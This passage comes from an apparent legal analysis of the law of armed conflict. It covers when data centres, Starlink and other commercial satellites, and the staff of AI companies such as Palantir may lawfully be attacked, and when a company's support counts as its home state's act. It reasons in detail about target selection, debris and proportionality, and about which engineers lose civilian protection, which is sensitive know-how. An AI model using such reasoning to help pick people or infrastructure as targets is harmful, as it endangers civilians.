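Suppose instead that the cloud company's software spreads the army's work evenly, 5 per cent in each building. All four buildings now contribute to military action, which exposes three more than before. But B would gain almost nothing by destroying any one of them, because the work would move to the remaining three, where it would need a little under 7 per cent of the capacity. A's officers may notice only a brief slowdown. To stop the army's work, B would have to destroy all four. On the ICRC's view, it would then have to count up to 95 per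 cent of the region's servers as civilian harm, or fewer if the customers share machines. On the American and Israeli view, the servers still would not count as civilian harm, and the only limits would come from the harm to people and the effect of losing an entire region on H's hospitals and emergency services.

In both versions, B needs to know where the work is running. It can learn of the contract from the press, but probably only the cloud company can tell which building handled A's requests on a given night, and the work may move the next day. Without good intelligence on the work's location, B must treat each building as civilian.

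## Commercial satellites and the operator's home state

Ukraine's army has fought most of its war using Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's American rocket company, SpaceX. Just before the invasion of February 2022, Russian hackers disabled the network of Viasat, an American satellite company that served Ukraine. Ukrainian officials appealed to Musk, who switched Starlink on and sent terminals, the small dishes that connect users to the satellites. According to *How Silicon Valley’s Satellites Can be Targeted* (Zellner and Potter, 2025), the army came to depend on these terminals for virtually all combat functions, including command, drone flights and target identification.

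Other companies supplied satellite images. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Satellites Assisting Ukraine Are 'Legitimate' Targets* (2022) names the American imaging firms Maxar and Planet Labs alongside Starlink as critical to Ukraine. In August 2022 a charity bought Ukraine's government exclusive use of one radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night.

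The home states of these companies were not fighting Russia. SCGA (2024), a Scottish policy institute, describes the dilemma of private actors taking sides in a war that their own governments have not formally joined. This raises the legal questions of whether Russia may attack the satellites and whether a company's help to Ukraine counts as help from its government.

### Russia's warning at the United Nations

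On 26 October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, objected in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to the military use of commercial satellites by the United States and its allies. He called it "indirect participation in military conflicts" and then warned, according to the official text quoted in EarthSky's *Russia threatens attacks on civilian satellites* (2022), that "Quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation." Vorontsov had used nearly the same words on 12 September, according to *Russia says private satellites could become 'legitimate target' during wartime*. Another Russian diplomat, Yermakov, repeated them around the General Assembly's 2023 session, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

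Most of this vocabulary is not part of the law of war. IHL has no "quasi-civilian" category, and, as with the Yandex strikes, retaliation does not justify attacking a civilian object. Alleging "indirect participation" by the United States does not amount to accusing it of being a party to the war. But Vorontsov's underlying point is serious, because the Ukrainian army's use of a satellite may make it a military objective.

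In September he had also argued that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty allows only peaceful uses of space. This argument is weak because the treaty reserves the moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but in orbit around the earth it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Armies have openly relied on satellites since the 1991 Gulf War.

Russia could carry out the threat, at least against one satellite at a time. In November 2021 it destroyed one of its own defunct satellites with a missile. *Leaked Slides Show China, Russia's Plan to Destroy Starlink* (Chiu, 2026) describes proposals from a secret Chinese-Russian military forum that range from diplomatic pressure against Starlink to physically disabling its satellites.

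### Which satellite, and at what moment

According to the Woomera Manual, an expert restatement of the law on military space activities, the rules on military objectives also apply in orbit. Twenty-four states commented on a draft of the manual. *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Dale Stephens, one of the manual's editors, and Joanna Jarose, reports the conclusion that military use can make a third country's civilian satellite a lawful target. Von der Dunk (2024), in *Outer Space as a Military Operational Domain and ‘The Law’*, also applies the rule to ground stations and satellites with mixed uses.

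An attacker must first decide which part of a satellite network it is targeting. The network consists of the satellites, the ground stations that connect them to the internet, the users' terminals and the radio signals between them. Russia may lawfully destroy a terminal on a Ukrainian drone, just as it may destroy the drone. Attacking a ground station in a country at peace raises the further question of whether Russia may use force there at all.

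The satellites themselves are harder to classify because they never stay over the country they serve. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 27,000 kilometres an hour and crosses Ukraine, about 1,300 kilometres wide, in roughly three minutes. During that time it may carry video from an attacking drone, and half an hour later it may be serving ships in the Pacific.

Whether a satellite is a military objective depends on its intended future use as well as its current use. Nearly every Starlink satellite whose orbit crosses Ukraine will come back and carry the army's traffic again. Most of the constellation therefore probably makes an effective contribution to military action all the time, rather than only during the few minutes at a time when each satellite is carrying that traffic.

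The second part of the test, a definite military advantage, is much harder to meet. Tara Brown, a military lawyer who taught at the US Naval War College, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Can Starlink Satellites Be Lawfully Targeted?* that an isolated attack would bring no definite advantage, because losing one satellite would barely disrupt the network and SpaceX could quickly replace it. The constellation had just over 2,000 working satellites when she wrote. It has since grown to more than 10,000, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Starlink*.

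Destroying the satellites overhead would help Russia only until the next ones arrived, a few minutes later. The same satellites serve everyone beneath their orbits, so to halve the number over Ukraine for good, Russia would have to destroy roughly half the constellation, or about 5,000 satellites. That would also halve service in every other country. The four states that have shot down satellites have so far hit only their own, one at a time.

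Starlink could still be a military objective, because many states assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. A campaign against thousands of satellites could therefore meet the test even if no single hit would, but it would create an enormous amount of debris.

### Debris and civilian users

The fragments of a destroyed satellite stay in orbit, moving so fast that even a piece one centimetre across is dangerous to most spacecraft. Russia's anti-satellite test in 2021 left more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. In the week of Vorontsov's speech, the International Space Station had to change its orbit to avoid some of them.

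Brown cites an estimate that 36,500 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres are already in orbit. If Russia destroyed 5,000 Starlink satellites and each left only a tenth as much trackable debris as the 2021 test, that would add 750,000 pieces, about twenty times the current number. An attacker would have to count the expected damage to civilian satellites, but not to enemy military ones. Brown concludes that a single hit is unlikely to be indiscriminate, but that an attack on the whole constellation would be, because the attacker could not limit its effects. She also finds it hard to imagine that such an attack could be proportionate.

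Brown also considers the ban in Additional Protocol I on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, which binds Russia, but her case here is less convincing. She measures "long-term" in months, as a separate treaty on environmental modification does, while lawyers usually measure it in decades under the protocol. She also infers how long Starlink's debris would last from a Chinese test in 2007, whose fragments may stay up for 40 years. But China's target was about 845 kilometres up, where there is almost no air to slow the fragments, and Starlink's satellites fly much lower. Their debris would probably fall back within years, which is still long enough to destroy many civilian satellites, so the argument from proportionality still holds.

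The loss of internet service carries less legal weight than the debris because, as with data centres, mere inconvenience does not count. Brown suggests that the loss might count where the service supports humanitarian work, as Starlink did in Tonga after a tsunami, or emergency services and air-raid warnings, as in Ukraine. Even then the harm might not be excessive, because cutting off Ukraine's army would be such a large military gain. The dispute over civilian servers in a shared building hardly arises for communications satellites, which have no separate civilian part that an attacker could spare.

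The duty of precaution points Russia towards jamming the signals or destroying terminals, since both affect only the war zone and leave no debris in orbit. The Woomera Manual's editors think jamming is unlikely to be an "attack" in the legal sense, and note that in more than 60 years no state has called the jamming of its satellites a use of force, except for early-warning satellites. However, Starlink has often withstood Russian jamming. When these methods fail, destroying satellites becomes more tempting but no more lawful, because it would create the same debris.

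### Where lawyers disagree

Most writers accept that Starlink's satellites can be military objectives. They disagree about how much that permits.

Zellner and Potter, two US Air Force officers writing in a personal capacity, are the most confident. They call the legal analysis unambiguous, though they add that Russia would need a robust proportionality analysis before attacking. As evidence of a military advantage, they cite the hacking of Viasat and reports that a break in service stopped a Ukrainian operation off Crimea. These examples show what Russia would gain by cutting off the service, but not what it would gain by destroying some satellites in a network that has thousands more.

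Brown agrees that the constellation is a valid target but doubts that Russia could lawfully attack it with missiles. Leiden Law Blog reaches a similar conclusion, mainly because the constellation's customers live in more than 150 countries and territories and in some places have no other connection. This argument is weaker than the one about debris, since many of those customers would lose only convenience.

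Frans von der Dunk, a professor of space law, leaves the question open in *Space Privateers or Space Pirates?* (Lieber Institute, 2024). He points out that one satellite may support a strike, a hospital and a third country at once. Beaulieu (2023), looking at the defender's side, treats Ukraine's use of Starlink and other states' apparent acquiescence as evidence that state practice allows armies to use commercial satellites. If so, an army that shares satellites with civilians does not automatically breach its duty to keep military and civilian objects apart.

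A missile attack on Starlink would probably be unlawful at any scale now conceivable, because a small attack would gain nothing and a large one would do excessive harm.

Musk proposed a different dividing line in October 2026, writing that Starlink could serve military infrastructure but not "unequivocally offensive strikes", which would make it "fair game", according to Meduza's *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026). Additional Protocol I makes no such distinction. It defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", and military action covers both. A link contributes to military action whether it guides an interceptor towards an incoming drone or a drone towards a refinery. Limits on offensive use might make Russia less eager to strike, but they do not restore a satellite's civilian status while it carries the Ukrainian army's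 other traffic. Musk makes a stronger legal argument in the same post, where he warns that destroying Starlink satellites could fill orbit with debris. That argument holds however Ukraine uses the service.

### Imaging satellites and Starshield

Imaging companies are more exposed to attack than Starlink because they have far fewer satellites, so losing one may leave a gap in coverage. The clearest case is the ICEYE satellite reserved for Ukraine. If the army picks targets from its images, the satellite contributes directly to military action, and there are no other customers whose losses must be weighed. The debris from destroying it might still rule out a missile strike. But temporarily blinding its sensor would leave no debris, and both Russia and China have ground-based lasers that can do this.

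For a company such as Maxar, which has many customers, it matters when the army uses its satellites. If the army asks for new pictures of a particular airfield, the satellite that takes them is in military use. If the army only buys old pictures from the company's archive, it would still have them after the satellite was destroyed.

SpaceX also runs Starshield, a military service for governments that Ukraine's forces use. Leiden Law Blog puts it at only about 200 satellites and says that it still relies on the main Starlink system. As long as army traffic passes through the commercial satellites, selling it under another name does not change their status. Moving all military traffic to satellites built only for armed forces would solve this problem of mixed use. Those satellites are military by nature, whatever they are doing at a given moment, and the ordinary Starlink satellites would regain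 their protection as civilian objects.

Full separation would also make the military network easier to attack. An enemy would gain more from each hit, since one satellite is 0.5 per cent of a 200-satellite network but only 0.01 per cent of Starlink. It would also have to weigh only the harm from debris, because the network would have no civilian users. An army's satellites are therefore safest when it shares them with millions of civilians, which is why the duty to separate military from civilian networks is so hard to enforce.

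Starshield makes a bigger difference to the position of the United States. Ukraine has access to it under a contract with the US government that expires in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). A company that sells to Ukraine on its own account raises the question of whether its conduct counts as its government's, but here the government is the contracting party, so arranging the service is plainly an act of the state.

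### Space law and the home state

In most fields a state is not responsible for what its companies do, but space is an exception. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. A state must authorise its companies' space activities and supervise them continuously. According to von der Dunk, this was a 1960s compromise between the United States, which wanted room for private companies, and the Soviet Union, which did not want to deal with them and insisted on holding their governments directly responsible.

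Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty turns a company's service to a belligerent into the home state's own act. Von der Dunk reads the article broadly, arguing that most states with national space laws apply it to whatever their nationals do in space and to whatever anyone does in space from their territory. On this reading, a state is responsible whether or not it took part, so the United States would be responsible for Starlink even if no official had ever discussed Ukraine with SpaceX. But he accepts that the treaty's drafters did not settle how far a company's acts count as the state's own in an armed conflict.

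Some writers conclude from the broad reading that a commercial operator could bring its home state into a war. Gutzman warns that a company serving a belligerent from space risks having its home state declared a belligerent too, and Just Security's *The Outer Space Treaty and Promoting Responsible Use of Space* argues that Article VI could draw the United States into direct conflict with Russia. Massingham and Stephens say that a commercial operator's autonomous systems could, in theory, use force in space and so bring a state into a war.

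The Woomera Manual rejects this extension. It concludes that Article VI may apply broadly to responsibility or liability under space law, but does not settle whether a state has used force or carried out an armed attack. Wang (2023), in *The complex neutrality of commercial space actors in armed conflict*, also doubts that Article VI can serve as a rule of attribution, the legal step that treats private conduct as a state's own. He suggests looking at how much the home state knew about the company's involvement and how much it supported the company.

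The text supports both readings. It makes states responsible for national activities, and also for "assuring" that those activities comply with the treaty. The first phrase supports von der Dunk's broad reading, because it would be redundant if the article created only a duty of supervision. The second supports the narrow reading, because it shows that the drafters' main concern was compliance with space law. The narrow reading has better practical results, since under the broad one a company could take its country into a war without any decision by the government.

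Even under the broad reading of Article VI, attributing a company's service to its home state does not change what kind of act it is. If Starlink's service to Ukraine counted as an American government service, the United States would be supplying internet access to a state at war, to which it already openly gives weapons. Whether either kind of support makes the United States a belligerent depends on the rules about support, not on Article VI.

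*Dual-Use Satellites and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Niiles, 2026) gives the example of a satellite that one state licenses, a second uses in a war, and the second state's enemy attacks. Niiles, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues that the law permits the attack because of the second state's conduct but holds the licensing state responsible for the satellite. The mismatch is real, but she goes too far in saying that the law accidentally allows an attack on a neutral state, because the separate rules on resorting to force still protect that state.

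### The general rules of attribution

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers only activities in space. AI and cloud services on the ground come under the general rules on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001. Under these rules, private conduct counts as the state's own only in a few exceptional cases.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and courts. A private company is not a state organ, and even a state-owned company is normally separate from the state.

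A state is also responsible for the acts of a private body that its law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison and may discipline inmates. Selling a language model to a ministry is not an exercise of governmental authority. Choosing targets for an army would be much closer to one, but the authority would belong to the army's state, so the provider's home state would be no more responsible.

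The third route applies when a private party acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have for the party's acts to count as its own. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force, but that this support did not make the rebels' crimes acts of the United States. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

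The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser standard in the Tadić case of 1999. It held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state must finance or equip the group and also help to plan or coordinate its military activity, but it need not order each act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use this standard for state responsibility, reasoning that it stretched the connection between the state and the conduct too far. The court left open whether the standard might help to decide if a conflict is international.

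The dispute over whether attribution requires effective control or only overall control makes very little difference for AI companies, though it matters a great deal for militias. The Yugoslavia tribunal meant its looser test, overall control, for organised armed groups, and even that test requires the state to have a role in planning military activity. Licensing, subsidising or buying from a provider does not give a government either kind of control over the provider's dealings with a foreign army. In practice, the state would have to instruct the provider for those dealings to count as the state's own.

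SpaceX's Starshield shows how much can depend on one instruction. In October 2026, Ukrainian terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connection. Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit the service came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that a senior US official denied that President Trump had asked for it and that the White House blamed a "technical malfunction". CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites sources who described the limits as Musk's own decision.

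If the White House gave the order, the restriction was an act of the United States under the general rules. If Musk decided alone, it was SpaceX's act under those rules, and only the broad reading of Article VI could attribute it to the United States. The technical effect on a drone pilot would be the same either way. Outsiders may never learn which account is true, and they will often face the same uncertainty when a government and an AI company have close dealings.

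The fourth route is adoption after the fact. In 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that their occupation became an act of Iran once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. The state must acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own, so approval alone is not enough. A minister who praises a company for helping an ally has not adopted the company's conduct, but a government comes much closer if it lists the company's service in its official aid package and decides to keep it running.

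### When support makes a state a belligerent

Even if a company's support counts as its home state's, it may not make that state a party to the war. The Geneva Conventions apply to armed conflicts between states but do not define how a third state joins one, and there are three main views on this.

The narrowest view of when a state becomes a party to a conflict starts from the common definition of an international armed conflict as a resort to armed force between states. On this view, a state becomes a party if its own soldiers fire the weapons, but not if it only sends weapons or information, because then it has not itself used force against the enemy.

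The ICRC takes a wider view, which it developed for multinational forces. A state that supports a side in an existing war becomes a party when its support is part of the collective conduct of the fighting. Refuelling a bomber during its mission or supplying intelligence for a particular strike counts. Arms deliveries and training help an ally build up its forces but are too far removed from any particular operation to count.

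The broadest view relies on the law of neutrality. Wang quotes the position that a state can become a co-belligerent through "systematic or significant violations" of its neutral duties. On this view, regular arms deliveries by a government would be enough, because the traditional rules forbid a neutral government to supply war material. Wang himself concludes that IHL, not neutrality law, determines who is a party, but he thinks serious consequences make a claim of lost neutrality more credible.

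The broadest view is hard to call law because it has so little support in state practice. Under this view, the dozens of governments that have sent Ukraine arms since 2022 would all be belligerents, though they insist that they are not parties to the war.

Intelligence sharing is more contested because it ranges from supplying general information to contributing directly to a strike. A warning of an incoming Russian missile helps Ukrainians reach shelter. Regular reports on Russian troop movements help Ukrainian commanders plan, and a ship's coordinates, sent to a waiting missile crew, help sink it. On the ICRC's view, sending the coordinates probably makes the sender a party to the conflict and sending the warning does not, while lawyers disagree about the troop reports. On the narrowest view, none of the three makes the sender a party unless it also shares in the decision to strike.

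A satellite link is hard to place on this scale. It carries a drone's control signals throughout an attack, so it is closer to the fighting than a delivery of shells, but the operator chooses no target and may not know that an attack is under way. Starshield, which is provided under a contract with the US government, is the strongest case for calling such a service part of the fighting on the ICRC's view. Even that case is weaker than the one for targeting intelligence, because the network carries whatever its user sends.

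Becoming a party to a conflict is also different from committing an armed attack, which gives another state a right to use force in self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons or logistical support to rebels could be an unlawful use of force but was not an armed attack. Under the law on the use of force, unlike under IHL, it matters who started the war. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and the UN Charter allows other states to help it do so. A state supporting Ukraine might therefore become a party to the war without breaking any rule on the use of force, and Russia would gain no right of self-defence against it.

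### Provider P on the ground and in orbit

In the example, provider P of state N sells its model to the army of state A, which is at war with state B. P is not an organ of N and does not exercise N's governmental authority. If N merely permitted the sale, even by granting an export licence, P's conduct is not attributable to N, because permission is not an instruction. The six engineers who sit with A's targeting staff do not make N responsible either. If they act on the instructions of A's officers, their work counts as A's conduct.

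The answer changes if N's defence ministry tells P to give A's officers access and help them choose targets. P's conduct is then attributed to N, and on the ICRC's view N may become a party to the war if the help contributes to particular strikes. If N tells P only to supply a general office assistant, that conduct is also attributed to N, but it is too remote from the fighting to make N a party to the war on either the ICRC's view or the narrowest one.

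If P instead provides satellite internet to A's army, N must authorise and supervise the service. On the broad reading of Article VI, P's support for A is N's own act from the start, even if no minister knows about the contract. On the Woomera Manual's reading, N has used no force and is responsible only for P's compliance with space law. On both readings, B can complain directly to N, and N cannot dismiss the matter as private.

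P's satellites would also be more exposed than its data centres in one respect, because B could reach them without entering the territory of N or any other state. B would still need a right to use force.

P could move between the two regimes without changing its product. If it put the servers that run its model into orbit, Article VI would cover them, and N would have to supervise an AI service that it could previously have left alone. If the servers stayed on the ground and A's soldiers reached them through another company's satellites, that company's home state would be responsible for the link, and the general rules would still govern N's responsibility for P.

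## Company staff and direct participation in hostilities

On 31 March 2026, a month into the war with the United States and Israel, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared eighteen companies legitimate targets. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists five software and internet companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir), seven makers of computers, chips or network equipment (Apple, Cisco, Dell, HP, IBM, Intel and Nvidia), and Boeing, GE, G42, JP Morgan, Spire Solutions and Tesla. The Guards accused American technology firms of designing and tracking the assassination of Iranian officials, and threatened to destroy a company facility for every further assassination after 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. They advised employees to leave their workplaces immediately "to preserve their lives" (GDN Online), and told people living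 within a kilometre to evacuate.

The list is strange. It includes JP Morgan, which is a bank, and two firms that Quartz notes are from the Gulf, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the Dubai cybersecurity supplier Spire Solutions. Amazon and Anthropic are missing, although Iranian drones had hit Amazon's data centres on 1 March. Quartz understood the threat to apply to the companies' sites in the Middle East, not their offices in the United States.

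The law of war does not let an attacker classify people by employer. Each employee is a civilian, whom Iran may attack only while that person takes a direct part in hostilities. The Guards' deadline does not change this, since a civilian who ignores a warning is still a civilian. The threat also made an attack depend on the next killing by the United States or Israel, not on anything the employees did. But the accusation has a serious basis, because someone who picks out a particular official for a missile strike probably takes a direct part in hostilities, whoever employs them.

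### The ICRC's three criteria

No treaty defines direct participation. The ICRC consulted experts for five years, but they disagreed on several points, and in 2009 it published its own view, the *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance is not binding, but most lawyers start from its three criteria, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation. Michael Schmitt, who took part in the meetings and became a prominent critic of how the ICRC applies the criteria, also starts from them.

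The first criterion is the threshold of harm. An act meets it if it is likely to impair the enemy's military operations or capacity, and almost any amount of impairment is enough. Examples include wiretapping the enemy's high command, clearing its mines, and passing on targeting information for an attack. If there is no military harm, the act must be likely to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Cutting off a town's electricity does not meet the threshold on its own, even where it is illegal.

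The second criterion is direct causation, which the ICRC takes to mean that the act brings about the harm "in one causal step". The ICRC therefore excludes acts that only build up an army's capacity to do harm later, such as researching, designing and producing weapons or supplying fuel, electricity and finance. But an act that would cause no harm by itself can meet this criterion if it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. In a drone attack, for example, one person may fly the aircraft while others mark the target, process the data and relay the orders. All of them take a direct part in hostilities, although few would directly cause a death alone.

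The third criterion, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Stealing army equipment for private use does not meet it, because the theft harms the army but is not designed to support its enemy. The criterion depends on the purpose of the act rather than the person's motives, so even a civilian who acts under compulsion can lose protection from attack. A driver who does not know that the vehicle carries a remote-controlled bomb keeps that protection.

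A civilian's distance from the fighting and importance to the war effort do not by themselves determine whether they are taking a direct part in hostilities. A cook who feeds soldiers at the front is not, but a hacker on another continent may be. The ICRC considers munitions workers protected from direct attack, even though no army can fight without ammunition. Its examples show that similar activities can be classified differently.

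| Activity | Direct participation | No direct participation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving ammunition | Driving it to an active firing position at the front | Driving it from a factory to a port |
| Handling bombs | Loading them onto an aircraft for an attack | Shipping them to another storehouse for unspecified use |
| Instruction | Preparing troops for a specific operation | General recruitment and training |
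| Homemade explosive devices | Planting and detonating them | Assembling and storing them in a workshop |
| Expertise and information | Sending tactical targeting information to attacking forces | Scientific research and weapons design |

Software companies do work that resembles the examples in both columns. Their researchers design general products, and their engineers may help an army apply them to newly received intelligence.

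### How close the cause must be

Nearly all the disagreement about such people concerns direct causation. Schmitt's objection grew out of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where insurgents often assembled roadside bombs near where they would soon use them. These bombs caused more coalition casualties than any other weapon, but under the ICRC's interpretation, the person who assembled one was no more a participant than a worker in a distant munitions factory. The experts with military experience firmly rejected this interpretation.

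In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Schmitt returns to a test he first proposed in 2004, which asks how critical an act is to the direct use of violence against the enemy. In his view, a civilian who performs an indispensable function in making that violence possible participates directly in hostilities. He would resolve doubtful cases in favour of finding participation, partly because this would give civilians a reason to keep away from military operations.

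He also draws on Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer who separated the general "war effort" from a "military effort" that included wartime research on radar and rockets. Parks's rule of thumb was that a civilian may be a lawful target if the government excuses them from military service because they are worth more to the war in their civilian job. Few countries with large AI companies now conscript their engineers, but the same reasoning would easily extend to senior AI researchers.

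Nils Melzer, the ICRC lawyer who led the work on the Guidance, answered that such tests invite self-serving use. *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral researcher at Newcastle University, describes his reply and largely accepts it. She argues that if criticality were the test, an enemy could target any specialist whose expertise was vital to a state's military success. The Guidance expressly rules out indispensability as a substitute for direct causation.

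The United States does not follow the ICRC's Guidance. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts it with the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which calls for weighing all the facts of a case together. Under the Manual, a civilian can participate directly by contributing effectively and substantially to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. An Iranian lawyer would find it much easier to argue that an American software engineer fits that wording than the ICRC's.

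### The Iranian nuclear scientists

Whether the Iranian nuclear scientists Israel killed in June 2025 were directly participating in hostilities depends heavily on which test is used. On 13 June, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile programme and senior commanders, and killed scientists it described as key to developing a nuclear weapon. The scientists were not firing weapons, and Iran had no nuclear weapon.

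Schmitt assumes for the sake of argument that the scientists were significant figures in a rapid weapons programme. Harm is then easy to show, because Iran's mere possession of a nuclear weapon would change what its enemies dared to do. The belligerent nexus is also present if the scientists were knowingly working on a weapon. On causation, he applies a test of criticality and leans towards calling the attacks lawful, though he says he lacks the facts about each person's work and the programme's progress.

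An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, counts nuclear scientists working for Iran's defence ministry as direct participants in hostilities. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor*, academic opinion is overwhelmingly against this view, although the United States has described civilians in key weapons posts as "quasi-combatants". A footnote in the ICRC's own text notes that some experts doubted whether scientists could remain protected in extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear experts of the Second World War, where one person's knowledge might decide the conflict.

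The footnote records doubts but does not set a rule. Under the ICRC's test, the scientists were protected unless they belonged to the armed forces. Their work was several steps away from any attack, and nobody had planned an operation that it could be part of.

The ICRC's test is also the better one. Criticality measures how valuable a person is to the enemy, and a government at war can call almost any gifted engineer invaluable. Schmitt's argument is strongest for nuclear weapons because they are so unlike other weapons. It would be harder to make for a language model, particularly one that an army could replace with a competitor's.

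### What is known about Maven and Claude

The best-documented link between an AI company's staff and air strikes is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the US military. Google worked on Maven first, to help analysts search drone video, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, now uses Maven to generate possible targets from classified and public data, match them with munitions and assess the damage after a strike.

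Maven is part of a longer targeting process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff assemble thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist then matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units. Maven compresses some of these stages, but Defense Department policy still requires humans to select every target.

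Officials and executives have confirmed less about the use of AI in the Iran war than the coverage suggests. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, but he did not name a product. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, calls the war the first large combat operation that AI really drove in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). The Pentagon gave Breaking Defense figures for Maven's growth, including one day when it processed about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), but would not give specific examples from Iran.

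Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that "our products are integrated with Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Gizmodo reports that when the interviewer brought up Maven's reported role in targeting Iran's supreme leader, Karp said he could not go into specifics. Keskin Kalyon writes that Karp confirmed Claude's use in the Iran war, but in these remarks he confirmed only that Palantir's products included Claude. Mathews (2026) calls Palantir the main channel through which the Defense Department has used Claude.

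The claims about targeting come from anonymous sources. Three people familiar with Maven told the *Washington Post* that Claude was embedded in the system, which was providing real-time targeting and prioritizing targets in Iran. The News International carried the report. The Decoder's summary adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave precise coordinates.

Defense One doubts that Claude itself did this. Citing Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, it reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly and works more like an interface that helps Maven's other parts operate together. The parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, is also cautious about the reports and points out that AI tools have spread through armed forces' office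 systems as well as their operational ones.

If Claude is an add-on, the people who made it are unlikely to meet even Schmitt's test of criticality. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic from its contracts and turned to OpenAI and others as replacements, and Karp expected to integrate other models. The engineers who keep Maven itself working during a campaign come closer to performing an indispensable function.

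### Staff by what they do

A **model trainer** is the easiest case. Training a general-purpose model is research and design, which the ICRC does not count as direct participation, and the trainer usually does it without knowing of any operation. Training a version specially for an army is still design. Training would count as direct participation only if it were done for a predetermined attack, for instance to teach a model to recognise one ship that a submarine was waiting to sink.

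A cloud technician who replaces failed drives and keeps the network running supplies a service, much as an electricity worker does, even if the machines run an army's software. But the ICRC classes the defence of military objectives against enemy attack as direct participation in hostilities. A technician who fights off an enemy intrusion into an army's targeting system may therefore be participating directly. Fighting off an unlawful attack on a hospital's records does not count as direct participation, because defending civilians against unlawful violence lacks belligerent nexus. Cloud security teams protect both kinds of customer and may not know which kind an intruder is after.

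Prompt engineers are harder to classify. They write and adjust the instructions that a model receives with each request, such as which sources to trust and what to look for. An engineer might spend the war improving these instructions so that a model finds missile launchers more reliably in intelligence reports. This work harms the enemy's military capacity and is meant to support one side, so the only doubt is whether it causes the harm directly.

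Keskin Kalyon argues that a Palantir engineer who helped operate Maven during the campaign against Iran may be a direct participant. She treats the US targeting campaign as the predetermined operation, so the engineer need not know which strikes will follow. She relies on Melzer's example of a trainer, who can participate directly by preparing others for a hostile act without knowing exactly when or where they will carry it out.

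An engineer who improves a targeting model for use throughout a war is maintaining capacity, not directly participating in hostilities. The ICRC says that preparing "a general campaign of unspecified operations" is not direct participation, and a bombing campaign against thousands of targets, most of them unknown when the engineer does the work, looks very much like one. The best comparison for treating her as a participant is the ground crew that loads bombs for an attack, because the crew participates even if the pilot chooses the target in flight. But the crew is preparing a particular mission. The engineer does the same if she adjusts the model one night so that it can find the launchers that a waiting squadron will bomb before dawn.

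In her conclusion, which is narrower than her argument about the campaign, Keskin Kalyon limits the loss of protection to staff who operate systems such as Maven to provide real-time tactical intelligence integral to a concrete, coordinated operation. Under this limit, most of Palantir's employees, including those who work on its general AI infrastructure or in human resources, stay protected.

Mouratidi is more restrictive, noting that maintaining existing equipment may not meet the requirement of direct causation. She points to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, whose experts could not agree whether someone who develops and supplies malware is participating directly in hostilities. In the case they considered, the supplier clearly knows that the customer will use the malware for attacks, but not against whom. The prompt engineer is in a similar position, if anything further from the harm, because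 officers still have to read the model's output and decide what to do with it.

A forward-deployed engineer who installs software, trains officers to use it and repairs it is not directly participating in hostilities if this work supports the customer's operations in general. The engineer does participate directly by running the model on that night's drone images, checking the result and giving the coordinates to the officers planning the strike. This is close to two of the ICRC's examples of direct participation, identifying targets and analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces. Palantir's assurance that its software "does not make lethal decisions" does not change this, because people can participate directly without deciding whether to fire, as artillery spotters do.

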